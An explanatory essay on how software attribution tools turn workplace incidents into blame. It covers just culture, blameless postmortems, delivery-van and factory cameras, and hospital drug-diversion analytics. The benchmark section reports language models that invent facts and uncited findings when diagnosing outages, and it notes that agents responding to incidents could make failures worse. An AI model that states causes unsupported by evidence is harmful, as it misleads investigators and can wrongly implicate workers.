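# Effects of AI-Assigned Blame on Safety Culture and Incident Reporting

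## What do just culture, blameless review and psychological safety mean?

AI-assigned blame occurs when software attributes a workplace incident to a named or identifiable person and the organisation treats that attribution as a finding of fault. An incident is any event that caused harm or loss, or could have. Attribution tools, which link an incident to a person, a team or a cause, are now used in delivery vans, factories, hospitals and software companies. They raise a question of safety as well as fairness, because organisations learn about many hazards only when people choose to report them, and people who expect blame may stay silent. The ideas for analysing this problem predate the tools and come from aviation, medicine and, later, software operations. They were developed with human managers and investigators in mind, so applying them to software means extending them.

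An invented case helps distinguish the terms. Hanna, an engineer at an online retailer, has to change how long the payment service waits for a bank to answer. The settings page doesn't show a unit. She types 30, meaning seconds, but the service reads the value as milliseconds. A colleague reviews the change, makes the same assumption and approves it, and the release system sends it to every server at once. Payments start to fail within a minute, and the service stays down for forty minutes. Six minutes into the outage, an attribution tool posts a message in the company-wide incident channel that gives a configuration change as the probable cause, followed by Hanna's name. The tool works by comparing the time of a failure with the log of recent changes. Three weeks earlier, another engineer had typed the same wrong value, corrected it before release and told no one.

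The message is right that Hanna's change caused the outage, since payments would have continued without it. But showing the unit beside the box would also have prevented the outage, and a gradual release would have confined it to a few servers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies safety science to AI systems, describes accidents as the product of several contributing factors, often without a single root cause, and points out that an accident can happen when no component has failed. No component failed in this outage, because the payment service did exactly what a limit of 30 milliseconds required.

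Responsibility means having duties. Hanna has a duty to explain her change and help undo it. The team that owns the settings page has a duty to repair the page, even though nobody on that team touched anything that day. Blame adds the judgement that a person was at fault, which depends on what she knew, what she intended and what a careful engineer would have noticed. The change log records none of this. AI-assigned blame begins when the retailer treats a message about what caused the problem as a judgement about who was at fault.

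### Why organisations need people to report

The other engineer's slip was a near miss, an incident that could have caused harm but did not. Nothing broke, so no alarm went off and there was no failure for a tool to trace. The retailer could have learned of the slip only through a voluntary report, one made by someone who could have kept silent. If it had received one, it might have labelled the box in time.

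The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, based his account of safety on this dependence. An organisation that has had no accidents for a while stops being wary. Reason thought the best, and perhaps only, way to keep it wary was to collect and analyse information from incidents, near misses and regular checks. The people closest to the hazards hold much of that information, but they have reasons to keep it to themselves. Reporting is extra work, management may do nothing with the reports, and most people would rather forget a mistake than write it down. Above all, they may fear reprisals against themselves or a colleague, though how much fear actually reduces reporting is an empirical question with its own literature. The physician Lucian Leape told a US congressional subcommittee in the late 1990s that hospital reporting systems captured only 2 to 3 per cent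 of major errors.

Safety culture, the shared values and habits that shape how an organisation treats risk, has four parts in Reason's scheme:

- a reporting culture, in which people are willing to report their own errors and near misses;
- a just culture, in which they trust the organisation to treat them fairly when they do, and know where acceptable conduct ends;
- a flexible culture, in which authority passes to whoever has the expertise during an emergency and returns to the usual hierarchy afterwards;
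- a learning culture, in which the organisation draws the right conclusions and is prepared to make large changes because of them.

Together they make what he called an informed culture, which he treated as the same as a safety culture. He thought managers could build one. Following the anthropologist Geert Hofstede, he accepted that nobody can reliably change adults' values according to a plan, but he thought organisations could change their practices. From two aviation reporting programmes he took five practices that affect reporting: protection from discipline as far as practicable, confidentiality, a separation between those who collect reports and those who can punish, quick and useful feedback, and a form that is easy to fill in.

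### Where to draw the line

Most writers now use "just culture" to mean a policy under which an organisation punishes reckless or malicious conduct but not honest error. Reason argued that a reporting culture depends on a just culture. He thought it unacceptable to punish every unsafe act regardless of circumstances, but he also rejected a general amnesty, because frontline workers know who habitually bends the rules and would not respect it. The aviation version, in EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), an issue of the European air-traffic body's safety magazine, protects staff whose conduct is "commensurate with their experience and training", but not in cases of gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. In the same magazine, Ivaldi, Bracco and Scala's *Moving Beyond the Good, the Bad and the Ugly* stresses that it is a mistake to equate just culture with having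 no blame at all.

Reason proposed a sequence of questions for judging how culpable a person is for an unsafe act. The first is whether the person intended both the act and its consequences. If so, the matter is probably one for the courts. The next questions are whether the person had taken alcohol or drugs, and whether there was a medical reason for it. The investigator then considers whether the person knowingly broke a safety procedure, and whether that procedure was available, workable and correct. Finally, in a test Reason borrowed from Neil Johnston, the investigator considers whether someone with similar qualifications and experience would have acted differently in the same situation, with events unfolding as they did at the time. If the answer is "probably not", blame serves no purpose. If the answer is yes, the investigator must still look for gaps in training, selection or experience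 before considering negligence. Reason guessed from experience that 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts would turn out blameless.

Hanna does well under this test because her reviewer read the number exactly as she had. But the best evidence in her favour is the near miss three weeks earlier, which nobody reported.

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, did much to bring just culture into American health care. His primer for hospital executives, *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001), used four overlapping labels: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. In one of his scenarios, the rules require a phlebotomist, who takes blood samples, to label the tubes at the bedside. The patient dislikes the bright light, so she turns it off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, where she puts the patient's label on somebody else's tube. The patient later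 has a transfusion reaction. The phlebotomist made an error and knowingly broke a rule, but Marx did not call her reckless, because she saw no significant risk in what she was doing. He then asked whether she would have told the same story had she known that admitting the violation could bring discipline.

By the time of PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview on a US government patient-safety site, Marx was using three classes of behaviour. Human error is inadvertent: the person did something she did not mean to do. At-risk behaviour is a choice, typically a shortcut, by someone who does not see the risk or wrongly believes that it is justified. Reckless behaviour is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key*, an article from the Institute for Safe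 Medication Practices, matches a response to each:

- After a human error, the organisation consoles the person and redesigns the system.
- For at-risk behaviour, it coaches the person to see the risk and removes whatever made the shortcut attractive, such as a slow machine or praise for speed.
- Reckless behaviour calls for discipline, up to dismissal.

The class depends on whether someone knowingly disregarded a serious risk, not on whether she knowingly broke a rule, and the article criticizes many hospitals for confusing the two. In Marx's view, the harm does not matter either, because people answer for the quality of their choices. Hanna and the engineer before her made the same error and should get the same treatment, although one error stopped every payment and the other stopped none.

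Hanna's behaviour would have been at-risk if she had doubted the unit but released the change without checking, because nobody on her team checks small changes and the team admires speed. It would have been reckless if she had known that a wrong value would stop payments, thought hers might well be wrong, and released it anyway so that she could leave early. The log entry would still contain only her name, the number 30 and the time, so an attribution tool that works from the log cannot distinguish the three cases, and somebody has to ask Hanna what happened.

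Even with her account, the line is less firm than it looks. Marx's categories have changed from four to three and then, in a 2019 summary, to five, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021). In the 2007 interview Marx also conceded that an organisation cannot decide by itself what is reckless, because local habit also affects what counts as reckless. Everyone would condemn a surgeon who did not scrub before an operation, but he estimated that doctors on ward rounds skipped the required hand hygiene about half the time, and they kept their privileges.

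### Dekker's restorative alternative

In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), Dekker, a safety scientist at Griffith University in Australia, said that the hard part of using these categories is deciding which one fits the evidence from a real event, and he asked who has the power to decide. He cited work by Terry von Thaden in American hospitals, where doctors typically found the outcomes of just-culture procedures just, while nurses typically found them unjust. He proposed including people from across the hierarchy on the panel, so that a theatre nurse, for instance, would help to judge a surgeon.

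This objection also applies to attribution tools, because the choice of data to record determines whose conduct can be examined. The log includes Hanna's change but not the decision to release every change to all servers at once, which a manager may have made in a meeting two years earlier.

Dekker's *Restorative Just Culture Checklist* (2024) contrasts retributive accountability with the restorative kind that Dekker proposes. In the retributive approach, people ask which rule someone broke, how serious the breach was and what the consequences should be. In the restorative approach, they ask whom the incident hurt, what those people need and who is obliged to meet those needs. Dekker plays on two meanings of "account", which can be something a person settles or pays, or something a person tells and others learn from.

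In the payment outage, someone asking the restorative questions would start with the customers and the support staff who spent the afternoon apologising to them. The questions would also cover Hanna, as what Dekker calls a second victim, a practitioner who is also harmed by the incident. She would be obliged to say truthfully what she did and to help put it right. The retailer would be obliged to support her return to work and to repair the page and the release system. This process can start without anyone first deciding which category she belongs in.

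Robert Wachter, the physician who interviewed Dekker, asked him about surgeons who simply refuse to use a safety checklist. Dekker said he would consider punishment only once he was convinced that nothing in the system could reasonably explain the refusal. He and Marx therefore differ mainly over how early to ask about individual fault and how much an organisation must rule out first. Practitioners are drawn to both positions. Van Baarle, Hartman and colleagues (2022), in *Fostering a just culture in healthcare organizations*, studied five Dutch organisations that were trying to build a just culture. Some staff took open dialogue to mean never pointing at an individual, and some of them worried that this made it hard to hold colleagues to account.

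### Psychological safety

A just culture is a policy, and people may still keep quiet even when the policy is fair on paper. Whether they speak up depends on a belief within their team. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School, in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), defined team psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". For incidents, this means a shared belief that admitting mistakes or raising concerns will not bring punishment or humiliation. The risk is social and often seems small. Someone who admits an error or asks for help may look incompetent, perhaps in front of the people who decide on promotions.

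Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from team cohesion, which can make members less willing to disagree, and from permissiveness and constant good cheer. It is a property of the team, so two teams under the same management and rules can differ. In her earlier hospital research, a nurse in one team said that mistakes were serious because the drugs were toxic, so nobody was afraid to tell the nurse manager. A nurse in another team at the same hospital said that people who made mistakes got "put on trial".

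People can believe it is unsafe to speak up even when the policy is fair. Ivaldi and colleagues describe operators who hesitate to report because their peers tease or judge them, despite a fairly designed reporting system. Even if Hanna's managers never consider disciplining her, her team could still learn from the message in a company-wide channel what happens to someone whose change fails.

### The blameless postmortem

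Software companies turned similar ideas into a form of review. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter by the company's reliability engineers, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident that covers its impact, what people did to resolve it, its root causes, and the actions that should prevent a repeat. A blameless postmortem examines conditions and decisions without seeking a culprit. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012 and reposted his account on his site, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*.

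At Etsy, engineers whose actions contributed to an outage gave a detailed account of what they did and when, what effects they saw, and what they had expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. Allspaw wanted to break a cycle in which a company punishes or shames an engineer, and engineers then stop trusting managers and keep details to themselves. Managers then know less about how the work is really done, so faults stay hidden and the next failure becomes more likely. The most useful thing Hanna could say is "I took the number to be seconds", which is not in any log.

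A blameless review presumes good faith from the outset. Google's engineers write postmortems as if everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. Allspaw argues that the action must have made sense to the person at the time, or the person would not have taken it. Kroll and colleagues recommend the same presumption but qualify it with "generally". The presumption is a rule for conducting the review, and it may be false in a given case. Marx, by contrast, wants to find out what the person knew before choosing a response. An organisation that uses blameless reviews needs a separate way to deal with sabotage or recklessness.

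A blameless review still describes what happened. Google's chapter acknowledges that these reviews are hard to write because the format clearly identifies the actions that led to the incident. People still disagree about whether a review should also name the person who took them. Engineers also remain responsible for their mistakes. Allspaw expected those who had made a mistake to help devise the repairs and to teach colleagues how to avoid it.

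The presumption is this firm partly because people judge past mistakes badly. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see past events as having been predictable. After the outage, the number 30 looks plainly wrong, though a competent reviewer had approved it an hour before. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it. ECRI's article uses the related term "severity bias" for responses that grow harsher as the harm grows. A manager with this bias would reprimand Hanna but not the engineer who caught the same slip in time. The fundamental attribution error is the habit of explaining other people's conduct by their character while overlooking their situation, so that "the box had no unit" becomes "Hanna is careless". According to Allspaw, Etsy's reviewers had to work against both hindsight bias and the fundamental attribution error.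 A message that contains only a change and a name probably makes the attribution error easier to commit, because it identifies a person but leaves out her circumstances.

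## Where does software already trace incidents to individuals?

The message that named Hanna came out of a sequence of steps that the retailer's tool shares with van cameras, factory cameras and hospital software:

1. Sensing: a device or program records something. The retailer's systems log every payment attempt and every change.
2. Detection: software marks part of the record as an event, usually because a number has crossed a threshold, such as the share of payments that fail.
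3. Identity: the software links the event to a person, as the change log did with Hanna.
4. Cause: the software, or somebody reading its output, states why the event happened.
5. Consequence: somebody acts on the result, for instance by repairing the page, coaching the person or withholding a bonus.

The order of these steps can vary. The retailer's tool arrived at a cause (the change) and then a name (its author), whereas a van camera's maker can know who is driving before anything goes wrong. Many tools also skip steps. A collision alarm that only beeps stops at detection. A scoring tool counts events against a person and goes from identity to consequence without stating a cause. A cause-finding tool like the retailer's usually leaves people to decide the consequence.

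Attribution turns into blame at the fifth step, when the consequence makes sense only if the person was at fault. The settings page can be repaired whether or not Hanna was careless, but reprimanding her is justified only if she was. Government Fleet, a trade magazine, describes a Florida city that changed only this step. In 2016 a union agreed to a pilot of in-vehicle cameras, and the city said it would not fire or discipline drivers for what the cameras caught. When the city made the system permanent, it began to allow discipline, and the drivers and their union objected. The city and the cameras' supplier said the footage had captured hundreds of "coachable" incidents. Under the new policy, a driver could be fired over a clip of late braking that the city had said it would not punish during the pilot.

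### Cameras in vehicles

Amazon's delivery vans are the best-documented example. Small contractors, which Amazon calls delivery service partners, employ the drivers and depend on Amazon for their income. Amazon began fitting cameras in its branded US vans in 2020 and expected nearly all of them to have cameras by April 2023. The device, made by Netradyne, has one camera facing the road, one facing the driver and two facing sideways, and it analyses all driving time, according to Jacobin's *Amazon Is Perfecting Total Surveillance of Its Workforce* (2026), by a former driver. The delivery app identifies drivers by facial recognition when they log in at the start of each shift, according to Rosenblum's opinion piece *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (2026).

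Internal documents reported in Vice's *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021) show how camera events affected contractors' ratings, though the thresholds may have changed since. The camera registered a following-distance event whenever the gap to the vehicle in front was 0.6 seconds or less, which is about eight metres at 50 kilometres an hour. Each week, Amazon divided a contractor's total events by its number of trips. Contractors with the top rating, "fantastic", typically had no more than five following-distance events per 100 trips. For signs and signals the limit was 50 events per 100 trips, with each red-light violation counting as ten stop-sign violations. Safety and compliance made up 40 per cent of the contractor's score. One owner said that a "fantastic" week brought an extra 15 cents per package, and another said that contractors went out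 of business without the bonus.

Each driver received a weekly rating, from "fantastic" down to "poor", and contractors passed the pressure from their own scorecards on to drivers. One contractor told its drivers that anyone with a single camera event that week would automatically lose their bonus.

Suppose a contractor has 20 drivers who each drive five routes a week. That makes 100 trips, so the whole company is allowed about five following-distance events. A driver in Los Angeles, whom Vice called Derek, said that a car cut in front of him every time he needed to turn right, and that the camera then told him to keep a safe distance. Five such turns would use up his company's allowance. The formula doesn't account for who closed the gap or for Reason's question of whether a similar driver would have done the same. It counts the event against Derek and his employer as if he had caused it,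 though it includes no finding that he did.

Other drivers described different kinds of wrongful flags. A driver in Alabama said the camera counted checking the mirrors before a lane change as distraction, because it meant turning away from the road ahead. Another said the camera mistook yield signs for stop signs and, a few times, flagged a stop sign on a dirt road that had none. Several drivers had begun to stop twice at junctions, once before the sign for the camera and again where they could see the traffic. These accounts come from six drivers and one contractor's owner, several of them anonymous, so they cannot show how often the camera was wrong, but they agree closely on the situations in which it was.

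Amazon replied that employees manually reviewed every event a contractor appealed, so that errors did not count against anyone. The owner who spoke to Vice thought appeals were futile because there were so many events and so little chance of overturning one. A driver in Oklahoma said staff at his company could not appeal unless they already had clear evidence. These accounts can all be true, because if review starts only after an appeal, a wrong flag remains whenever nobody has the time or standing to contest it.

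In written testimony to the New York City Council in 2026, Amazon said that the cameras alert drivers to unsafe behaviour and notify the contractors, who can then coach them. It didn't mention scores or bonuses in connection with the cameras. Amazon also said that the serious crash rate in the city improved by 35.7 per cent from 2024 to 2025, and credited this in part to the technology. Even if cameras prevent crashes, individual flags can still be unfair, and a fleet could become safer while Derek went on losing points for other people's driving. The former driver in Jacobin says that clips of alleged infractions go to Amazon, the contractor and the driver, and that the system has flagged some that never happened.

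The record may soon extend beyond the van. Amazon has developed glasses with a display and a camera that give drivers directions and package details without a phone. Training with them has begun at some contractors, according to a drivers' forum post that Jacobin cites. The glasses turn on when the driver parks. Amazon presents them as safer and more convenient, and *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "the intent has never been stuff like surveillance". But a device bought for navigation still produces a record, and Amazon could later add detection and scoring without changing the hardware.

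Firefighters in Lake County, Florida, objected to the monitoring itself after the county put driver-facing cameras in its fire and ambulance vehicles. Edinger (2026), in *Lake County firefighters want AI cameras out of their trucks*, reported in October that crews found the cameras "too creepy". In WFTV's *Lake County commissioner seeks removal of driver-facing cameras* (2026), the commissioner Anthony Sabatini said the county had wanted information about driver behaviour and traffic safety. He called that goal important but thought the "intangible costs of constantly monitoring our employees" outweighed it, since crews already worked under great pressure. He planned to propose removing the cameras at the commission's meeting on 27 October. Neither his argument nor the county's stated aim depended on a wrongful flag or a punishment, which shows that people can object to a tool before it has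 attributed anything to anyone.

Fire departments can also argue that cameras protect their drivers from unfair blame. According to Varone, in *Dashcams, Bodycams, Security Cams & Fire Department Liability*, footage after a crash often shows that the other driver failed to yield or behaved unpredictably. He describes supervisors' periodic review of footage as a matter of accountability and consistency, not punishment. However, the footage that clears a driver comes from a road-facing camera, and the Lake County dispute was about the driver-facing camera.

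In emergency vehicles, software can also detect an event correctly but attribute it to the wrong person. Under a Brewster Ambulance policy (2023), staff sign in to a vehicle with a fob or an ID, and software attributes events such as speeding, hard braking and missed stop signs to the person who signed in. Someone else may be driving, such as a firefighter. The policy allows a reviewer to change such an alert so that it does not lower the wrong person's score. Better detection of hard braking would not prevent this mistake.

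The San Diego Fire-Rescue Department's *Surveillance Use Policy* (2025) covers a collision-avoidance radar system that leaves out drivers' identities and the steps that would follow from identifying them. The system keeps some video so that engineers can check what the radar detected, but the resolution is only 320 by 240 pixels, which limits its use for other purposes. Only about three engineers at the supplier have direct access to the data. City and department staff do not, so nobody who could discipline a driver can look up what the system recorded about that driver's shift.

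### Cameras in factories

Nissan's car plant in Canton, Mississippi, uses cameras that recognise workers' joints and the angles of their bodies. Carscoops' *Nissan’s AI Cameras Now Watch How American Factory Workers Bend And Walk*, drawing on a Business Insider report of August 2026, describes how the system compares each job with what Nissan calls the "golden cycle", an ideal version that sets the order for fitting the parts, the time the job should take and how the worker should move. The software flags workers who bend too far, hold an awkward position too long or do the steps out of order.

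Managers and engineers then look into the flag. They may coach the worker, move the worker to other jobs or change the workstation. Changing the workstation matters most here because it treats the job itself as a possible contributing factor. If a worker bends too far forty times a shift because the parts bin stands on the floor, a score would make her the worst performer on the line. An engineer who watches the clip could raise the bin, which would benefit every later worker at that station. The software's output is the same in both cases, and the result depends on what managers do with it.

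Nissan estimates that the technology has contributed to about $34 million in safety and health-related savings at Canton, and the manufacturing executive Victor Taylor said, "We're not talking about job elimination". Carscoops quotes Taylor and a process engineer but no assembly worker, so it is unclear how workers on the line experience the flags. They might be cautious because Nissan first looked into the system for training and efficiency, and only later found that it could spot harmful movements, and because the company is cutting jobs and capacity elsewhere. A record of who departs from the golden cycle could help an ergonomist, but it could equally help a manager choose whom to keep. Canton is the only Nissan plant with the system so far, and the company plans to extend it to Smyrna, Tennessee.

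Hsu (2026) reported in *Made in America* that the assembly lines at GE Appliances' cooking-appliance plant in LaFayette, Georgia, have camera systems trained to detect errors. Such a system needs no information about people. But if it records the station and time of an error, anyone with the shift roster can look up who was working there. A factory that wants to detect errors without tracing them to individuals therefore has to control access to the roster as well as the camera.

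### Suspect changes and written reviews

Programmers could look up the author of a line of code long before they had AI. Git, which most software teams use to keep the history of their code, has a command called "blame" that shows who last changed each line and when. Error-tracking services use the same history. When a program crashes, it can leave a list of the functions that were running, with the file and line number of each. The service looks up who last changed those lines and presents a recent change as the likely cause. Sentry, one such service, calls these changes "suspect commits", a commit being a saved change. Other tools, like the one at Hanna's retailer, rely on timing instead.

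Unlike van cameras, these tools report a cause. The cause comes with a name because every change has an author, and usually everybody on the project can see both. The person who last worked on the code is typically asked to fix the fault, which is often the quickest way to get it repaired because that person remembers what the code was meant to do. Naming Hanna would have been useful in this way if the retailer's tool had sent the message only to her and the engineers trying to restore payments, but it posted the message to the whole company.

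A change flagged as suspect can easily be the wrong one. The last person to touch a line may only have adjusted its spacing. Bulk reformatting caused this problem for so many teams that Git now has an option to leave chosen changes out of its "blame" output. The crash may also occur far from the mistake. If one function passes a wrong value to another, which then fails, the search starts with the author of the function that failed. Researchers have directly tested how often AI tools find the right cause.

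Newer tools also write the review. *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026) describes a 2026 online conference where a participant said that AI had saved a great deal of time in incident reviews by sifting the data, building the timeline and picking out patterns, and had also saved time on "conversations and interviews". (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping online services running.) John Allspaw, who described Etsy's blameless reviews in 2012, responded by asking what data the AI dismisses as unimportant and how it chooses which events belong in the timeline, since every timeline reflects somebody's view of what mattered.

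Hanna's outage shows why the interviews matter. A timeline made from the logs would run from her change to the first failed payment to the repair. It would be accurate but would leave out the missing unit, the reviewer's identical assumption and the near miss three weeks earlier. A written review also carries more authority than a message in a channel, and someone who reads it a year later may think the one person in the timeline caused the outage.

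Beth Adele Long, who answered questions alongside Allspaw, suggested that software could instead identify people during an incident to show the person in charge who knows the failing system best, whom to call, and who has worked so long that they need a break. This uses some of the same data about who did what, and it is useful even when nobody is at fault.

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea that AI agents should respond to incidents first. They would investigate, repair what they could and call a person only for something new, "with the evidence already assembled". Tane doubts that most teams will do this, while Hochstein expects that some will. A human investigator would then arrive after the software had proposed a cause, and would have to work backwards from it. Hochstein's main worry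 is that agents will try to repair a complex failure and make it worse. The agents' actions would then be among the contributing factors, but a tool that searched only for a human author could trace the incident to the engineer whose small change came first.

### Hospital drug-diversion analytics

Drug diversion in a hospital is the theft of controlled drugs, such as opioids, by people who handle them at work. It can leave patients in pain or expose them to contaminated syringes, and the person stealing is often addicted and in danger too. Hospitals can search detailed records for signs of it. Nurses commonly take these drugs from an automated dispensing cabinet, a locked machine that opens after a personal login and records the user, patient, drug and amount. The nurse then enters the dose in the patient's chart. If the package held more than the patient needed, the nurse discards the rest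 in front of a colleague, who signs as a witness.

Analytics software checks whether the amounts of a drug given, returned and discarded add up to the amount withdrawn. If a nurse removes 10 milligrams of morphine, charts 4 and records nothing else, 6 milligrams are missing. The software may also compare each person with colleagues on similar wards by how much they withdraw, how often they discard drugs and how long they take to record a dose. It combines these signs into a list of suspicious cases or a risk score. The software identifies people by their login, so if a nurse uses a cabinet that a colleague left logged in, the withdrawal goes on the colleague's record.

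Software that compares nurses with their colleagues can flag people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a hospital has 400 nurses and each month flags anyone whose drug withdrawals are more than two standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the average. If the figures follow a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of nurses will be above that line, so the software will flag about nine a month even if nobody steals anything. Real figures rarely follow the curve exactly, but someone will always be at the top of the list. A hypothetical nurse, Tomas, might be there because he works nights on a surgical ward, where patients need the most pain relief in the hours after an operation. He also charts his doses late, because he gives the drug first and records it when the ward is quiet.

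The software has not established why Tomas's figures are high, but a score labelled "diversion risk" already suggests that the cause is a crime. A camera alert for "distracted driving" does something similar on a smaller scale, describing the driver's state of mind when the camera has measured only the direction of the driver's face. Both labels suggest a cause, although the tools were built only to detect or to score.

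Fewer people usually see a diversion flag than saw Hanna's name. It goes to a small group, typically from pharmacy, compliance and security, and sometimes to the ward manager. The consequences can be far more serious than a lost bonus. The hospital may audit the nurse's records, interview and drug-test him, suspend him while it investigates, and report him to the licensing board. American hospitals must also tell the Drug Enforcement Administration about thefts and significant losses of controlled drugs.

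Disciplining a proven thief is consistent with a just culture. But a forgotten chart entry can leave the same gap in the records as a stolen dose, so a search for thieves also turns up nurses who were interrupted and forgot to chart. Investigators have to ask Tomas about those nights before they can tell whether he stole doses or forgot to record them.

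## How often do these tools find the right cause, and do human reviewers correct them?

Asking Tomas about those nights takes time and may hurt him, so the hospital has good reason to find out how often the software is right. Researchers have studied a related question most closely for software outages, where companies publish their own accounts of what went wrong and a tester can compare a model's answer with the official one. These tests score whether the model finds the technical cause, such as a bad setting or an overloaded machine. They don't cover whether a person was at fault, so they bear on the cause step of attribution and only indirectly on blame.

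### Tests on software outages

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, was the first public test based on written incident reports. It uses 950 reports that Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian published about their own outages. Tran, Ha and colleagues removed sentences that gave away the cause, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 summarize the rest, and asked eight language models to state the cause from the title and summary alone, without logs.

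The researchers then checked 375 answers by hand, one from each of three models (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1) for 25 incidents from each of the five services. They judged 99 answers correct, or 26.4 per cent. The models gave 34, 32 and 33 correct answers respectively, out of 125 each. Only 7 of the 375 answers matched the company's explanation precisely, and nearly all the other correct ones left out details. Among the 276 wrong answers, 84 contained invented facts and 73 rested on faulty reasoning. A model declined to answer for lack of evidence in only 16 cases. An attribution tool that behaved like this would nearly always name a cause, whether or not the evidence supported one.

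One of the wrong answers concerns an outage in July 2022, when customers of Google's cloud services could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. Google traced the problem to a configuration change in a load balancer, a system that spreads traffic across servers. The model's answer was that file uploads had failed, probably because of a problem with "the backend service, API, or database". This restates the symptom and adds a guess that would fit almost any outage, but it still scored well on the automatic measures, which compare wording, because it shared phrases such as "file upload" with Google's text. Tran and colleagues used only such measures to score GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, so its results don't show how often it found the cause.

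The official answers have limits too, because companies choose what to disclose. Tran and colleagues accept that a published explanation may leave out some causes. Google's report on a Gmail delay in April 2022 gives a configuration change as the cause, and its remedies include releasing future changes in stages instead of globally. If a model had answered that Google released changes to everyone at once, it would have named a real contributing factor, the same one as in Hanna's outage, but a grader comparing its answer with the official cause might well have marked it wrong.

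Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, gave models more information. They used two sets of about 150 faults each, deliberately introduced by testers into small online systems. They turned the logs and measurements into alerts and supplied a map of which parts depended on which. Six models with publicly downloadable weights had to suggest three possible causes for each fault, giving the location and type of each.

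Qwen 3 32B, the best of the six models, had the right place and type among its three guesses in 36 per cent of cases on the simpler system and 9 per cent on the larger one. Its first guess was right in 31 and 3.5 per cent of cases, respectively. Random guessing would have succeeded within three tries in 6 and 0.4 per cent of cases, so the model was using the evidence, but an engineer who acted on its first guess would usually have looked in the wrong place.

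Riddell and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort the reasoning in 3,073 of the runs into 16 kinds of failure. In one, which they call confused provenance, the model blames the component that detected a symptom instead of the one that caused it. In Hanna's outage, the shop's checkout page might have logged the most errors because every failed payment ended there. A model making this mistake would blame the checkout page, although it worked properly. The researchers found confused provenance at broadly similar levels across models but give no overall figure. Runs with another failure, fixing too early on one explanation, were at least 45 per cent less likely to reach a correct answer.

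If a tool mistook the person who reported a problem for the person who caused it, employees could draw suspicion by reporting. A nurse who records a short morphine count, for example, puts her own name beside the discrepancy. Riddell and colleagues found this kind of mistake in tests of software components, not people.

Neither test shows what the best current models can do. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and Riddell and colleagues chose only models that a company could run on its own machines, for privacy and security. The result was much better in a more recent study, *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), led from Microsoft Research and LMU Munich. The researchers simulated office work that AI agents divide among themselves, such as paying compensation and reviewing contracts. They then gave another model the records of 100 runs and asked it to find what had gone wrong. They knew that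 a particular failure had occurred in 44 of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro found all 44, Kimi K2.6 found 41, and Grok 4.20 Reasoning found 18.

GPT-5.6 Sol also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 runs. Some of those reports may have been correct, because a run could contain failures the researchers had not planned. The model's findings were much easier to check when the researchers required it to cite the recorded steps behind each one. With that requirement, 80 of 81 findings pointed to steps that existed, compared with 42 of 87 when the model wrote freely.

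This test gave the model the evidence it needed, including a record of every message and action in the simulation and the organisation's policies and permissions. Hospital wards and delivery rounds don't leave records this complete. Newer models and better records probably each explain part of the difference between 26 and 100 per cent, but the tests differ in too many ways to separate the two effects. None of the three tests gave human engineers the same cases, so they can't show whether a tool is better or worse than the person who would otherwise have made the diagnosis.

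Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, described a similar division between reading records and explaining them when speaking at QCon London, a software conference, about using the company's Claude models during outages. Palcuie (2026), in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, rated AI as superhuman at observing logs and traces, but warned that it still struggles to tell causation from correlation when looking for a root cause.

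A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how easily correlation can point to the wrong cause. Suppose the retailer's engineers release 100 changes at random times over a ten-hour day, and a disk fails for reasons unrelated to any of them. On average, five changes will have gone out in the half hour before the failure, and the chance that none did is below 1 per cent, so a tool that looks for a recent change will almost always find one. If Hanna makes 20 of the 100 changes, hers will be the most recent in about a fifth of such failures. Engineers who make more changes would therefore come under suspicion more often for failures they did not cause.

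### Why the errors may lean towards people

A tool can pick the wrong technical cause, which better models should do less often. It can also pick a real cause but miss others that aren't in its data, as the retailer's tool did with Hanna. A better model would still miss a staffing shortage if the file had no trace of one.

Diagnosis software for online services works mainly from metrics, traces and logs, the three kinds of data listed in a survey of 183 papers on AI in IT operations (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025). Metrics are measurements such as memory use, traces follow a single request from one service to the next, and logs record events such as errors, transactions and user actions. The log shows Hanna's change but not the missing unit, and none of the three would normally show that a staff shortage left her reviewer with too little time.

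These conditions are also hard to find by timing. The unit was already missing the day before the outage, so a method that looks for what changed just before the failure will overlook it. A person's action, by contrast, happens at a particular moment and is usually tied to a login. The same imbalance appears outside software. A van's camera measures the gap to the next vehicle but not how many parcels the driver still has to deliver, and a drug cabinet records each withdrawal Tomas makes but not how many patients he is looking after. The hospital may well have that information in a staff rota, but the software can use it only if somebody connects the two.

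The list of permitted answers can have the same effect. Riddell and colleagues instructed their models to choose from a fixed set of faults, such as high memory use, a missing file or lost network packets. This was reasonable because the testers had introduced those faults, but it meant no model could answer "too few staff" or "a confusing form". A camera that can only label speeding, distraction and following too closely is similarly restricted, since all three labels describe the driver.

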